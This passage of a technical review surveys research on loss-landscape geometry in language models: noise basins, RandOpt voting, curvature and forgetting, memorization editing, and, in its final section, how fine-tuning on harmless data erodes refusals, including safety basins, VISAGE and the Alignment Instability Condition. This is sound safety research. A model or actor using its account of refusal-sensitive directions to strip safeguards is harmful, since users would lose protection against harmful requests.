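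Even if 99.9 percent of random weight changes left a model's behavior intact, we would learn little about the effect of moving in any particular direction. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of seven billion weights moves the model a total distance of about 0.01 × √7,000,000,000, or 840, but typically only 0.01 along any single direction chosen in advance. If refusals disappeared after a step of 5 in some direction, random sampling would practically never reveal it.

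The worst-case landscape shows how the score changes along the most damaging direction. Chen and colleagues found that the score drops abruptly in that direction instead of staying level over a wide range. Fine-tuning directions gave results between those for random and worst-case directions. Gradients determine fine-tuning directions, so they aren't random, but ordinary fine-tuning isn't optimized to destroy the abilities being measured either. The width of a basin measured with random noise can therefore greatly overstate how far fine-tuning can move a model's weights without harming it.

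### Why the bottom looks flat

The plateau appears when answers are scored as right or wrong, but not when likelihoods are scored. Chen and colleagues argue that the plateau is more than a threshold effect because the wording of answers often changes within the basin. Suppose a model always writes its top-ranked token and noise changes that token at 1 percent of positions. Only roughly 13 percent of 200-token solutions (0.99²⁰⁰) would then stay the same word for word, so if the score stayed level, the model would usually be reaching the right answer with different wording.

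A right-or-wrong test score can stay level under small random weight changes while the model's probabilities change steadily, because the score counts many different texts as the same correct answer. A plateau in the score is therefore a poor guide to the curvature of the loss landscape, although it is a good guide to whether a slightly altered model will still pass the test.

### Are there better models nearby?

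An average score can also stay level because some noisy copies improve while others get worse. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured how often random noise improves a model. They define solution density as

density(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

where s is the benchmark score, θ is the trained weights, ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every weight, and m is the required improvement. If 30 of 1,000 noisy copies gain at least 5 points, the density for a 5-point improvement is 0.03.

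At σ = 0.005, density increased with size in Qwen2.5 chat models from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, for several values of m. When m is zero, density is the share of copies that match or beat the original. This share rose from 0 to 64 percent on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and from 8 to 60 percent on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines a few given numbers to make a target number.

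These results support the finding that larger models have wider basins, since this amount of noise damaged every copy of the smallest model on GSM8K. They are weaker evidence that better models are common nearby. If noise scattered the scores evenly around the original's, about half of the copies would match or beat it, or more than half with ties. The increase in copies that gain at least 5 points is stronger evidence, although some of those gains could be luck on a finite test.

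Gan and Isola also conclude that the better copies are specialists. They ranked 500 noisy copies on each of seven tasks, including math, coding, story writing and chemistry, and calculated one minus the average correlation between the rankings. This measure is 0 if the same copies do best at everything and 1 if the rankings are unrelated, and it increased with model size.

Unrelated random scores would also give a value of 1, so this measure can't distinguish specialists from chance. Small models might get lower values simply because noise that badly damages a copy lowers its rank on every task.

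A much smaller experiment suggests that useful variety among noisy copies of a model could come from varied training data. Gan and Isola trained a simple network to predict the next value of a curve. When they trained it on waves, lines and other shapes, copies with noise added to their weights continued a test line in many different ways, and some fit it better than the original did. When they trained it on lines alone, the network was already almost perfect and noise couldn't improve it. Without any training, small weight changes barely affected the predictions. Gan and Isola leave open whether varied training data also explain the effect in language models.

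### Choosing noisy copies and letting them vote

Gan and Isola turned the idea into a training method called RandOpt, which uses no gradients:

1. Make up to 5,000 copies of the model, each with different random noise.
2. Score every copy on 200 training questions.
3. Keep the 50 best copies.
4. On each new question, give the answer that most of these copies agree on.

In models with up to eight billion weights, RandOpt mostly matched or beat standard training methods, including reinforcement learning, for the same training compute. It raised the Countdown score of Llama 3.1 8B from 10.8 to 63.6 percent. The system has to run 50 models for each question, but further training on their answers can transfer much of the gain to a single model.

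Part of the gain comes from correcting the answer format. Gan and Isola tested a three-billion-weight model on GSM8K with a strict answer checker. Of the gain, 19.0 percentage points came from problems that the original model had solved but formatted incorrectly, and 12.3 points came from problems it had answered incorrectly.

Voting can also account for much of the improvement. If 40 percent of the copies answer a question correctly and no wrong answer gets more than 15 percent, the vote will nearly always be right even though most of the copies are wrong. Zhang, Yang and Kasneci (2026), in *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training*, report results for both single copies and the vote. The best single copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7 percent on Countdown, no better than the original. For OLMo-3-7B, another open model, the best copy raised the score from 64.8 to 74.4 percent,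 and voting raised it to 85.0 percent.

### The same gains without changing a weight

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, October 2026) reproduced the gains and tested how much of the model needs noise to produce them. With noise on all its weights, OLMo-3-7B improved from 66.6 to 90.8 percent on Countdown. Noise on just one component of its first layer gave at least 85 percent of that improvement.

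Dufour and colleagues then left all the weights unchanged and altered the model's output scores instead. A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary before choosing the next one. For each "copy", they drew one random bias per token and added the same biases to these scores at every position and for every question. As a result, one copy might be slightly more likely to write "so", and another to write "therefore". The selection and voting steps stayed the same.

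On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, this frozen model improved from 63.3 to 81.3 percent. Noise on all the weights reached 74.7 percent with the same number of copies (1,000) and votes (50). With 5,000 copies, weight noise reached 80.7 percent, nearly eliminating the difference.

The fairest comparison used the original code and 5,000 copies for both methods. The two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was better in three. The table shows the results for OLMo-3-7B. The last column shows a simpler method that has the unchanged model answer each question 50 times with some randomness, then uses the most common answer. The MATH-500 scores are lower than those above because this test had a lower limit on answer length.

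| Task | Original (%) | Weight noise (%) | Output biases (%) | Repeated sampling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| MATH-500 | 51.0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
| Olympiad problems | 27.0 | 38.0 | 39.9 | 38.2 |
| Short Python programs | 62.8 | 73.2 | 72.6 | 73.6 |
| Chemical reactions | 28.6 | 42.6 | 39.8 | 36.3 |

Most of this model's gain comes from sampling and voting. Choosing the best copies matters more in weaker models. On Countdown, a model with 1.5 billion weights scored 24.9 percent with repeated sampling, 33.2 percent with weight noise and 40.4 percent with output biases.

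Selection can also favor copies that use a shortcut. On the chemistry task, both weight noise and output biases raised this model's score from 6.3 to exactly 31.9 percent, the score for always naming the most common reaction type. A copy that looks like a chemistry specialist may just be more likely to give one answer.

Dufour and colleagues also looked for specialists among copies of an image model with 6.7 billion weights. They added noise to each copy's weights and trained a new classifier on its features. This should raise accuracy if some copies represent unfamiliar images better. Accuracy on the hardest group of images rose by at most one point on two datasets. Adding random biases to the unchanged model's class scores raised it by five to six points, mostly by correcting how often the model chose each class.

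### Is there still structure in the nearby weights?

These experiments refute the argument that RandOpt works because the trained weights are surrounded by specialists, since the same procedure works about as well with only one set of weights. But Gan and Isola measured solution density without any voting, and the frozen-model experiments don't explain why that density increases with model size. Dufour and colleagues also tested language models only up to 7 billion weights, whereas the density measurements go up to 32 billion.

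The noise levels also differ. Dufour and colleagues argue that small weight changes matter mainly because they shift the output scores roughly in proportion to the noise. In OLMo-3-7B, this linear approximation correctly predicted 89.7 percent of the changes in the top token at a noise level of 0.001, but only 47.2 percent at 0.004 and 25.3 percent at 0.006. Gan and Isola measured density at 0.005, where weight noise may have effects that a simple output shift can't reproduce.

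A more direct test is whether selected copies beat randomly chosen ones on new questions. Dufour and colleagues found that the best copy of OLMo-3-7B gained 11 points on the 200 Countdown questions used to choose it but only 2.4 on new ones. On a set of new questions, selected copies averaged 69.7 percent and randomly chosen noisy copies averaged 69.4 percent. Most of the selected copies' advantage on the training questions was therefore luck.

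Two of their other tests are less informative. In one, the noise vectors of the 50 best copies were nearly perpendicular to each other, like those of random copies. Zhang and colleagues note that independent random directions in a space this large are almost perpendicular whether or not they help, so comparing pairs can't reveal a shared pattern. In the other test, averaging the weights of the selected copies removed nearly all the gain on most tasks. However, the average of 50 unrelated noise vectors is only about a seventh as long as each one, so the averaged model is very close to the original.

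Zhang and colleagues looked for patterns across the most successful copies by splitting them into two halves and checking whether the noise in both halves varied along similar directions. The directions were more similar than chance would predict in all 25 combinations of model and task, but the two halves had a reproducible average direction in only 10. The useful changes therefore seem to share a small family of directions but usually no single one. The confidence bounds come from splitting the same copies repeatedly, so they don't measure how much the results would vary with new noise.

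Zhang and colleagues used this structure to combine 500 noisy copies into one change to the weights, giving more influence to copies that scored well and were compatible with the others. They kept the change only if it also helped on separate questions, then repeated the search around the new weights. The resulting single models scored an average of 8.1 points higher than the originals. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 10.8 to 42.3 percent on Countdown, although its best individual noisy copy had not improved on the original model.

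Some directions near the trained weights are useful, since voting can't explain an improvement in a single model. But they might work by changing the format of answers or how likely the model is to output certain tokens. Fitting a single set of output biases to the same questions would show how much of the improvement requires changing the weights.

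## Curvature, forgetting and memorized text

Fine-tuning a language model often erodes what it learned in pretraining, and the curvature of the pretraining loss helps predict how much. When researchers pretrained models to reach flatter regions of the loss, the models usually forgot less in fine-tuning and lost less performance when compressed, though not on every dataset. Curvature is also linked to memorization. Deleting the components of a model's weights that lie along the flattest directions of the loss removes most of its word-for-word recitation and some of its arithmetic and factual recall.

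### Forecasting how much a model will forget

Forgetting here means the rise in pretraining loss L after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning moves the weights θ by Δ, the rise is approximately

L(θ + Δ) − L(θ) ≈ gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

where g and H are the gradient and the Hessian of the pretraining loss at the base model. Long pretraining usually leaves the gradient small, so Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, drop the first term and split the second into a distance and a curvature:

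forgetting ≈ ½‖Δ‖²κ, with κ = ΔᵀHΔ/‖Δ‖²

Suppose fine-tuning moves the two-weight network with curvatures 100 and 1 by 0.06 along the steep direction and 0.08 along the gentle one, a total distance of 0.1. Then κ is (100 × 0.0036 + 1 × 0.0064)/0.01, or 36.6, and the forecast rise is 0.18. Halving the steep curvature would halve the forecast to 0.09. Moving twice as far in the same direction would quadruple it to 0.73.

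If pretraining stopped on a slope, the gradient term matters too. A slope of 0.5 in the direction of fine-tuning would add 0.05 to the loss over the same distance of 0.1. The forecast also becomes less accurate over longer distances, where the curvature changes. Nobody knows Δ until fine-tuning is over, so a forecast made beforehand has to guess the direction, as Kalra and colleagues did for mathematical text.

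### Why longer pretraining can make fine-tuning harder

Two base models with the same pretraining loss can perform differently on later tasks. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, showed this with artificial text, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They trained one transformer with 235 million weights normally and another with an extra objective designed to make it worse at later tasks. Both reached a loss of 3.20. The normal model scored 55.7 percent on a later task and had a Hessian trace of 8.0, while the other scored 50.2 percent and had a trace of 19.3.

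Liu and colleagues also saw this relationship in ordinary training, where there was no extra objective that could have raised the trace and lowered the score independently. After the loss had stopped improving, the trace kept falling and accuracy on later tasks kept rising, by 1.6 points on one dataset and 4.0 on another. They proved that the noise from small batches pushes a model that has reached the lowest loss towards flatter solutions.

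Training on real text is too expensive to continue to that point, and longer pretraining on real text can have the opposite effect. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion weights, to follow instructions. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was a better base model than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but after fine-tuning it was up to 3 percent worse at following instructions and about 2 percent worse on several standard tests. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in OLMo models with seven billion weights, at least up to 3 trillion tokens.

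Experiments on models with 15 to 90 million weights suggested a cause. When Springer and colleagues added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, the damage grew steadily with the amount of pretraining. At first the base model improved faster than the damage grew, but eventually the damage grew faster, and further pretraining made the noisy model worse.

The same thing can happen in a linear network simple enough to analyze. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers that network's loss by σ², but it also increases the damage from noise by about cσ, where c depends on the size of the noise. If c is 0.5, a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4 and adds 1 in damage, while a feature of strength 0.2 lowers the loss by 0.04 and adds 0.1. The network learns its strongest features first, so learning the later ones can raise the loss overall once the damage from noise is included.

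The learning rate may also be a cause, alongside the amount of text. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end of pretraining (annealing), and lower rates allow sharper solutions. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, studied two open models, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, whose developers held the rate constant for most of pretraining. Sensitivity to noise stayed level during that time and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

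Rofin and colleagues concede that this evidence is correlational. The learning rate also can't fully replace the earlier explanation, because Springer and colleagues' small models all ended at a learning rate of zero and still grew more sensitive with more text. But longer runs spend more steps at low learning rates, so the effects of more text and low rates are hard to separate.

In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained one- and eight-billion-weight models with and without annealing the learning rate. The models trained without annealing had a higher pretraining loss but ended in flatter regions of the loss landscape. After fine-tuning, they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points higher than the best annealed model of the same size. Those margins are small, and the score combined instruction following, knowledge and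 truthfulness, so it doesn't isolate forgetting.

### Pretraining for flatness

Watts and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether flatter base models forget less. They pretrained models with 20, 60 and 150 million weights on 4 to 192 billion tokens of web text. They tried three ways of lowering curvature: sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a higher peak learning rate, and shorter annealing. Their baseline was AdamW, the standard optimizer. They then fine-tuned the models on five datasets of code, math, instructions and music.

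A model can forget less because it has learned less, so Watts and colleagues fine-tuned every base model at many learning rates and compared runs that reached the same loss on the new data. In the 60-million-weight model with the most pretraining, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 after ordinary pretraining and by about 0.1 after SAM, or 80 percent less. SAM's advantage at this model size grew with the amount of pretraining. SAM helped least with the instruction data, probably because that data most resembles the web text.

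When Watts and colleagues compared models with equal pretraining loss, those trained with SAM forgot less. This is evidence against the idea that SAM helps only because it trains more slowly and so works like early stopping. SAM did tend to leave the base model with a similar or slightly higher pretraining loss, and less trained models are less fragile. On three of the five datasets, the ordinary 60-million-weight models became more fragile once their pretraining loss had fallen to around 3.43, but the SAM models did not.

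The two changes to the learning rate also reduced forgetting, but they made the base model somewhat worse. Forgetting kept falling as the peak rate rose, even beyond the rate that gave the lowest pretraining loss. Annealing over the last 5 percent of training gave the best balance between learning and forgetting, while annealing over the last 20 percent gave the lowest pretraining loss.

Quantization provides a test without fine-tuning. It stores each weight in fewer bits, so the model takes up less memory. Four bits allow only 16 values, so almost every weight shifts slightly, and the loss should rise less in a flatter model. In the small models with the most pretraining, the rise was between a third and a half as large with SAM as with AdamW. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) also found lower quantization error at higher learning rates when the rest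 of the training recipe stayed fixed.

SAM takes much more compute because it calculates a second gradient at each step. Watts and colleagues found that using it only during annealing, the last 10 percent of training, kept much of the benefit for about 10 percent more compute, which made a larger test practical. They took OLMo-2-1B, which had already seen 4 trillion tokens, and trained one copy with SAM and another with AdamW, each on 50 billion more tokens. The SAM copy averaged 42.9 percent on ten benchmarks, and the AdamW copy averaged 43.2 percent.

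When both copies were fine-tuned to the same loss on MetaMath, a set of math problems, the SAM copy lost 31 percent less of its benchmark score than the other copy. It lost 22 percent less with a second math dataset and 35 percent less with a dataset of instructions. SAM did not reduce forgetting with MusicPile, a collection of text about music, although some of its largest gains in the small models had been on that dataset. In one passage, Watts and colleagues say SAM helped on all four datasets, but in their conclusion they report the MusicPile failure, which they cannot yet explain.

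Rounding the weights to 4 bits cost the SAM copy 40 percent less of its average score, counting both losses from the AdamW copy's starting score. Most of that advantage comes from GSM8K, the school math benchmark:

| Benchmarks | AdamW, original (%) | AdamW, 4-bit (%) | SAM, original (%) | SAM, 4-bit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 44.0 | 21.6 | 42.5 | 35.2 |
| Average of the other nine | 43.1 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 41.2 |
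| Average of all ten | 43.2 | 38.9 | 42.9 | 40.6 |

On the other nine benchmarks, the SAM copy lost only about 17 percent less. With one copy of each kind, it is also hard to know how much the figures would vary between training runs.

### Does lower curvature explain the benefit?

These experiments are interventions, which makes them better evidence than a correlation among finished models. The base models in each comparison had the same architecture and saw the same text, so differences in size or data can't explain the results. All three methods moved forgetting in the expected direction, although each could also change something other than curvature.

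Watts and colleagues checked this in the 60-million-weight models by measuring κ along the path of fine-tuning on code. κ was lower in the models trained with SAM and fell as the peak learning rate rose. It increased faster with AdamW as pretraining went on, consistent with the growing fragility.

The forecast was less accurate. It usually overestimated the loss after fine-tuning, and the error grew with the amount of pretraining and with the fine-tuning learning rate. Watts and colleagues treat the forecast as a rough upper limit on forgetting and conclude that lowering it explains the gains. But because the limit is loose, the forecast can fall without any change in forgetting. For example, the true rise in loss could stay at 0.5 while the forecast falls from 2 to 1. Curvature is a plausible main cause, but these measurements don't establish how much of the 80 percent it accounts for.

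In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) emphasize a different cause, limited capacity. A small model trained on enough text has little capacity left, so it must overwrite old knowledge to store anything new. They pretrained models with six million weights mostly on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish, with a penalty for changes to each model's predictions on text it had generated. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other.

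Capacity can't be the whole explanation either. Marek and colleagues found that, among models of this size with equal pretraining loss, those pretrained at a higher learning rate forgot less. A flatter base model may not always be necessary, though. When they taught Llama 3.2 1B a language for designing computer chips, their penalty removed almost all the forgetting without any change to pretraining.

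A rise in pretraining loss doesn't prove that a model has lost knowledge. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that left out some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing text that used the missing rules, and their loss on such text rose. Yet they could still interpret those rules when a prompt used them, and this ability lasted for orders of magnitude more training steps. A loss forecast based on curvature therefore predicts a possibly reversible change in the model's outputs.

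### Memorized text and the flattest directions

Average loss can also stay low while a rarely used ability disappears. Memorized text is an extreme case, because the weights that store one passage may affect almost nothing else.

Earlier research found that the loss on a memorized example is unusually sharp, because small changes to the weights spoil an exact recitation. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* that averaging over many examples reverses this, making the directions used for memorization flatter than the shared ones. Suppose a model learned from 1,000 texts, and one direction in its weights has a curvature of 5 for every text. Another direction has a curvature of 500 for a single memorized text and none for the others. The average curvature is then 5 for the shared direction and only 0.5 for the memorizing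 one. Deleting the flattest directions should therefore remove recitation and preserve widely shared abilities.

To find those directions, Merullo and colleagues used K-FAC to approximate the curvature of the loss for the weight matrices of MLPs. For each matrix W, they recorded its inputs a and the gradients g of the loss with respect to its outputs, over about 20 million tokens. They averaged aaᵀ to get a matrix A and ggᵀ to get a matrix G. If v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, and u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, the curvature for a change to W in the direction uvᵀ is about λμ. The curvature is high if the inputs often activate v and the loss is sensitive to changes in the output along u.

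The edit then takes three steps:

1. Write W as a sum of pieces (uᵀWv)uvᵀ, one for each pair of eigenvectors.
2. Rank the pieces by λμ and keep the steepest until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature.
3. Set the remaining pieces to zero.

For example, if G has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and A has 3 and 1, the four pieces have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first makes up 60 percent of the total, so an edit with a 60 percent threshold keeps it and deletes the other three.

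Merullo and colleagues applied this threshold to two matrices in each of three layers of OLMo-2 7B. They tested the model on passages it had memorized, giving it 64 tokens and checking whether it wrote the next 48 exactly. It did so for 99.9 percent of the passages before the edit and 3.4 percent afterward. On famous quotations, which played no part in choosing the edit, exact recitation fell from 99.9 to 16.1 percent. With a competing method that learns from examples of memorized text, the model still recited 60 percent of the quotations. The K-FAC edit also raised the loss on ordinary text by about 0.18.

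The effect on other abilities varied widely:

| Task | Share of the original score kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99 |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86 |
| Math | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16 |

In one GSM8K problem, the edited model reproduced the original model's reasoning word for word, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Its accuracy barely changed on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78 percent on naming the heads of companies.

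Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether arithmetic suffers because the model has memorized sums or because exact calculation relies on a few specialized directions. The choice of text may also matter, because they averaged the curvature over general text, where calculation is presumably rare. The directions that calculation needs could therefore look flat even if the model calculates by a sound method. Watts and colleagues found a similar weakness when they rounded the AdamW copy to 4 bits, which halved its GSM8K score but barely affected most other benchmarks.

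The language model results don't show that curvature is essential to the edit. In the 7B model, a method that used only the singular values of the weight matrices, without any data, did almost as well with similar side effects, leaving 3.0 percent of the passages and 17.5 percent of the quotations. K-FAC had a clearer advantage in the 1B model, where it left 27.7 percent of the quotations and the singular-value method left 39.6 percent. It also did better in an image classifier that had memorized wrong labels. Both methods cut the memorized answers from 81.6 to 3.5 percent, but K-FAC recovered the true label for 66.5 percent of the mislabeled images, compared with 58.9 percent for the singular-value method. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have erased the memorized text permanently, and they expect that further training could bring it back.

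Curvature with respect to the input, rather than the weights, can also indicate memorization. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the curvature on training images diverges from the curvature on validation images as an image generator starts to memorize. But the curvature for a single image did not indicate how many copies of it the model produced.

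## Can geometry predict when fine-tuning weakens refusals?

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can make it comply with harmful requests it used to refuse. Several geometric measurements track this damage after it happens. Predicting it is harder, and the forecast based on curvature missed the kind of dataset where a warning would have been most useful. Scoring each training example by the direction it pushes the weights has worked better.

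In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose from 6.2 to 75.4 percent. Its score on a test of general knowledge changed much less, falling from 68.6 to 55.0 percent. In further experiments, training on ten examples of proper refusals brought compliance with harmful requests down to zero, which suggests that fine-tuning had suppressed the ability to refuse without erasing it.

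### The safety basin and its score

Peng and colleagues call the region in which a chat model keeps refusing under random weight changes its safety basin. They summarize the basin with a score called VISAGE. They scale a random direction so that a step of α = 0.1 changes each layer by 10 percent of the length of its weights, then compute

VISAGE = average of 100 − S(α), for α between −0.5 and 0.5 and S(α) below 100

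where S(α) is the percentage of harmful requests that the altered model complies with. Suppose S is 0, 0, 20, 60 and 100 at five points. The last point doesn't count, and the others give 100, 100, 80 and 40, so the score is 80.

As written, this formula ignores the width of the basin. If compliance jumped from 0 to 100 percent at the edge, the score would be 100 no matter how close the edge was. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and leave width to future work. The score also depends on the system prompt, the instructions that a chat model receives before each conversation. For one Mistral model, the score ranged from 21 to 86 across five prompts.

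Peng and colleagues propose the VISAGE score to predict how well a model's refusals survive fine-tuning, whatever data is used. They compared two models, Llama 2 (which scored 85.3) and Vicuna (73.3), after fine-tuning both on openly harmful examples. Vicuna complied with harmful requests more often, as its lower score predicted, but only by 1 to 4 percentage points on the larger test. With only two models to rank, a random score would also get the order right half the time.

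In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made a second comparison, using harmless data. They fine-tuned two models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, another collection of ordinary instructions, and chose the examples by the size of the gradient each one produced.

| Training examples | Qwen 2.5 7B: VISAGE | Qwen: compliance (%) | Llama 3.1 8B: VISAGE | Llama: compliance (%) |
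|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.5 | 2.1 | 67.7 | 3.2 |
| Medium gradients | 65.5 | 5.8 | 59.3 | 4.9 |
| Random choice | 57.0 | 12.7 | 52.8 | 9.8 |
| Largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4 | 48.9 | 15.1 |

Within each model, VISAGE fell as compliance rose, so the score does track how much refusals weaken. But the starting scores did not predict which model would comply more after fine-tuning, because Qwen started with the higher score and complied more often in all three cases. Bach and colleagues set the range of α separately for each model, so the two starting scores may not be comparable. Even a perfect starting score would give only one forecast per model, so it couldn't account for the choice of fine-tuning examples, which alone tripled the final compliance rate.

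### Narrow in some directions

VISAGE samples random directions, which fine-tuning doesn't follow. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two specific directions in Llama 2 7B. The alignment direction runs from the base model's weights to the chat model's. The harmful direction is the change in weights from fine-tuning on harmful examples. The model kept refusing over a wide range along the alignment direction but quickly stopped refusing along the harmful one. Yang and colleagues call this a narrow safety basin.

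They also treat the directions orthogonal to the alignment direction as the dangerous ones, but only some of them can be dangerous. Almost every random direction is nearly orthogonal to the alignment direction, yet random changes within the safety basin leave refusals intact.

Yang and colleagues applied the idea by penalizing movement away from the alignment direction during training. Across five data mixtures containing up to 20 percent harmful examples, the penalty cut average compliance from 21.5 to 4.1 percent without lowering accuracy on the new task. When all the data were harmless, compliance was low both without the penalty (2.4 percent) and with it (1.6 percent), so the result is weak evidence about harmless fine-tuning. The penalty may work partly by keeping the total weight change small.

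Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, doubt that any set of directions is specific to safety. They studied five models with roughly one to seven billion weights. For each, they found the main directions in which alignment training had changed the weights, then kept only the part of a later fine-tuning change that lay along them. Keeping this part, rather than the part along random directions, made models more harmful after harmful fine-tuning and better at math after math fine-tuning. Removing the alignment directions from a change learned on mixed data lowered math ability more than removing random directions did, and reduced harmfulness no faster. Any training seems to have a large effect along these directions. A large movement along them could therefore signal a large change in behavior, but not whether refusals or some other behavior will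 change.

### The Alignment Instability Condition

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer and colleagues propose that fine-tuning starts out avoiding the directions in weight space that refusals are sensitive to, then bends into them. This could explain how unrelated fine-tuning weakens refusals even if they depend on only a few directions among billions. Random steps would rarely disturb them, because in a model with three billion weights, a random step puts only about one part in three million of its squared length into any 1,000 chosen directions.

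Let F be the Fisher matrix for refusals at the original weights and P the projection onto its d steepest directions. Let g and H be the gradient and Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

1. Low-rank sensitivity: the d largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the rest add up to at most a small number ε.
2. Initial orthogonality: the gradient barely points into the sensitive directions, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
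3. Curvature coupling: the bending of the path does point into them, so ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ.

Gradient descent with very small steps moves the weights by about −tg + ½t²Hg after training time t. Under the second condition, −tg has almost no component in the sensitive directions. Under the third, ½t²Hg does have one, so movement in those directions grows like t². The loss of refusals grows with the square of that movement, so it should grow like γ²t⁴/8.

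A model with two weights, u and v, shows the effect. Suppose the refusal loss is 50u², which has curvature 100 along u and doesn't depend on v, and the fine-tuning loss is uv − v. At u = v = 0, the fine-tuning gradient points only along v, so training starts by raising v. Once v is positive, lowering u also reduces the fine-tuning loss, and u drifts to about −½t² after training time t. The refusal loss is about 0.00125 at t = 0.1 and 0.02 at t = 0.2, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

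The published proof of the fourth-power law has a gap. Its formula for the loss of refusals, ½dᵀFd, can be off by an amount on the order of the cube of the distance moved, which here is t³. For short times t³ is larger than t⁴ (0.001 against 0.0001 at t = 0.1), so the error could cancel the guaranteed damage in the period the law describes. The two-weight example avoids this problem because its refusal loss is exactly quadratic, but a proof for real models would need a further argument.

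### Which conditions have researchers checked?

Springer and colleagues measured only the first condition. They compressed each weight matrix's gradients to 4,096 numbers, computed Fisher matrices from 100 safe answers, and found that the eigenvalues fell steeply. But a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so it would look low-rank for any skill.

Guo and colleagues made the more informative comparison. In their starting model, the largest eigenvalue made up 49 percent of the measured total for refusals and 27 percent for science questions. This supports the idea that refusals depend on fewer directions, but refusals are also worded more alike than science answers are, which could produce the same difference.

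Guo and colleagues' other results fit less well with the idea that refusals lie in a sharp region. Extra safety training lowered the largest eigenvalues about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised the largest eigenvalue in one of the last layer's weight matrices 11-fold for refusals, but only 1.2-fold in the science-question comparison. They think this local sharpening makes refusals fragile.

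It could equally result from the lost refusals. Their Fisher matrix uses the gradient of the log-probability of a fixed refusal, which shrinks as that refusal becomes more probable. With two possible outputs, if the probability of refusing falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the squared gradient rises 2,500-fold with no other change in the network.

If sharpness caused the damage, a training method that reduces sharpness should prevent it. Guo and colleagues tried both ASAM, the version of sharpness-aware minimization that uses adaptive sharpness, and LoRA. The table shows compliance with harmful requests after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

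| Method | Llama, 100 examples (%) | Llama, 5,000 (%) | Qwen, 100 (%) | Qwen, 5,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.4 | 71.2 | 63.6 | 57.9 |
| ASAM | 63.3 | 68.5 | 32.7 | 60.3 |
| LoRA | 2.4 | 44.8 | 4.5 | 9.1 |

ASAM, which is designed to find flat minima, helped preserve refusals when the model was fine-tuned on 100 examples but made little difference with 5,000. LoRA preserved refusals far better, though it isn't designed to find flat minima. The methods used different batch sizes, which may explain part of the difference.

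Springer and colleagues did not measure the second and third conditions or test whether damage grows with the fourth power of time. They think calculating the curvature would take too much compute. However, checking the third condition requires only the product Hg, not the full Hessian, so a direct test on small models looks feasible.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on timing. It tracked models during fine-tuning on harmless data and measured how far their weights moved in a "danger" direction, the direction in which training on harmful data moves them. In Qwen3-8B, a safety score fell from about 5 to 4 during most of this movement, then dropped below 1 as the movement slowed. Llama 2 behaved similarly, but Llama 3.1's score fell more evenly on one of two datasets.

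Springer and colleagues' theory predicts late, sudden damage like this, but the cause here is different. In the theory, movement into sensitive directions starts slowly and speeds up. In Qwen3-8B, the movement was fastest at the start, and refusals collapsed once the weights had moved far enough, as if they had crossed the edge of a basin. This doesn't refute the theory, because the danger direction may differ from the steepest Fisher directions.

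### The Overlap Score as a forecast

Springer and colleagues also propose a practical measure, the Overlap Score. For each weight matrix it is

OS = (R·ΔW)ᵀ F (R·ΔW)

where ΔW is the change from fine-tuning, written as one long vector, and R is the random compression to 4,096 numbers. Apart from a factor of one half, this is the quadratic estimate of how much refusals will suffer.

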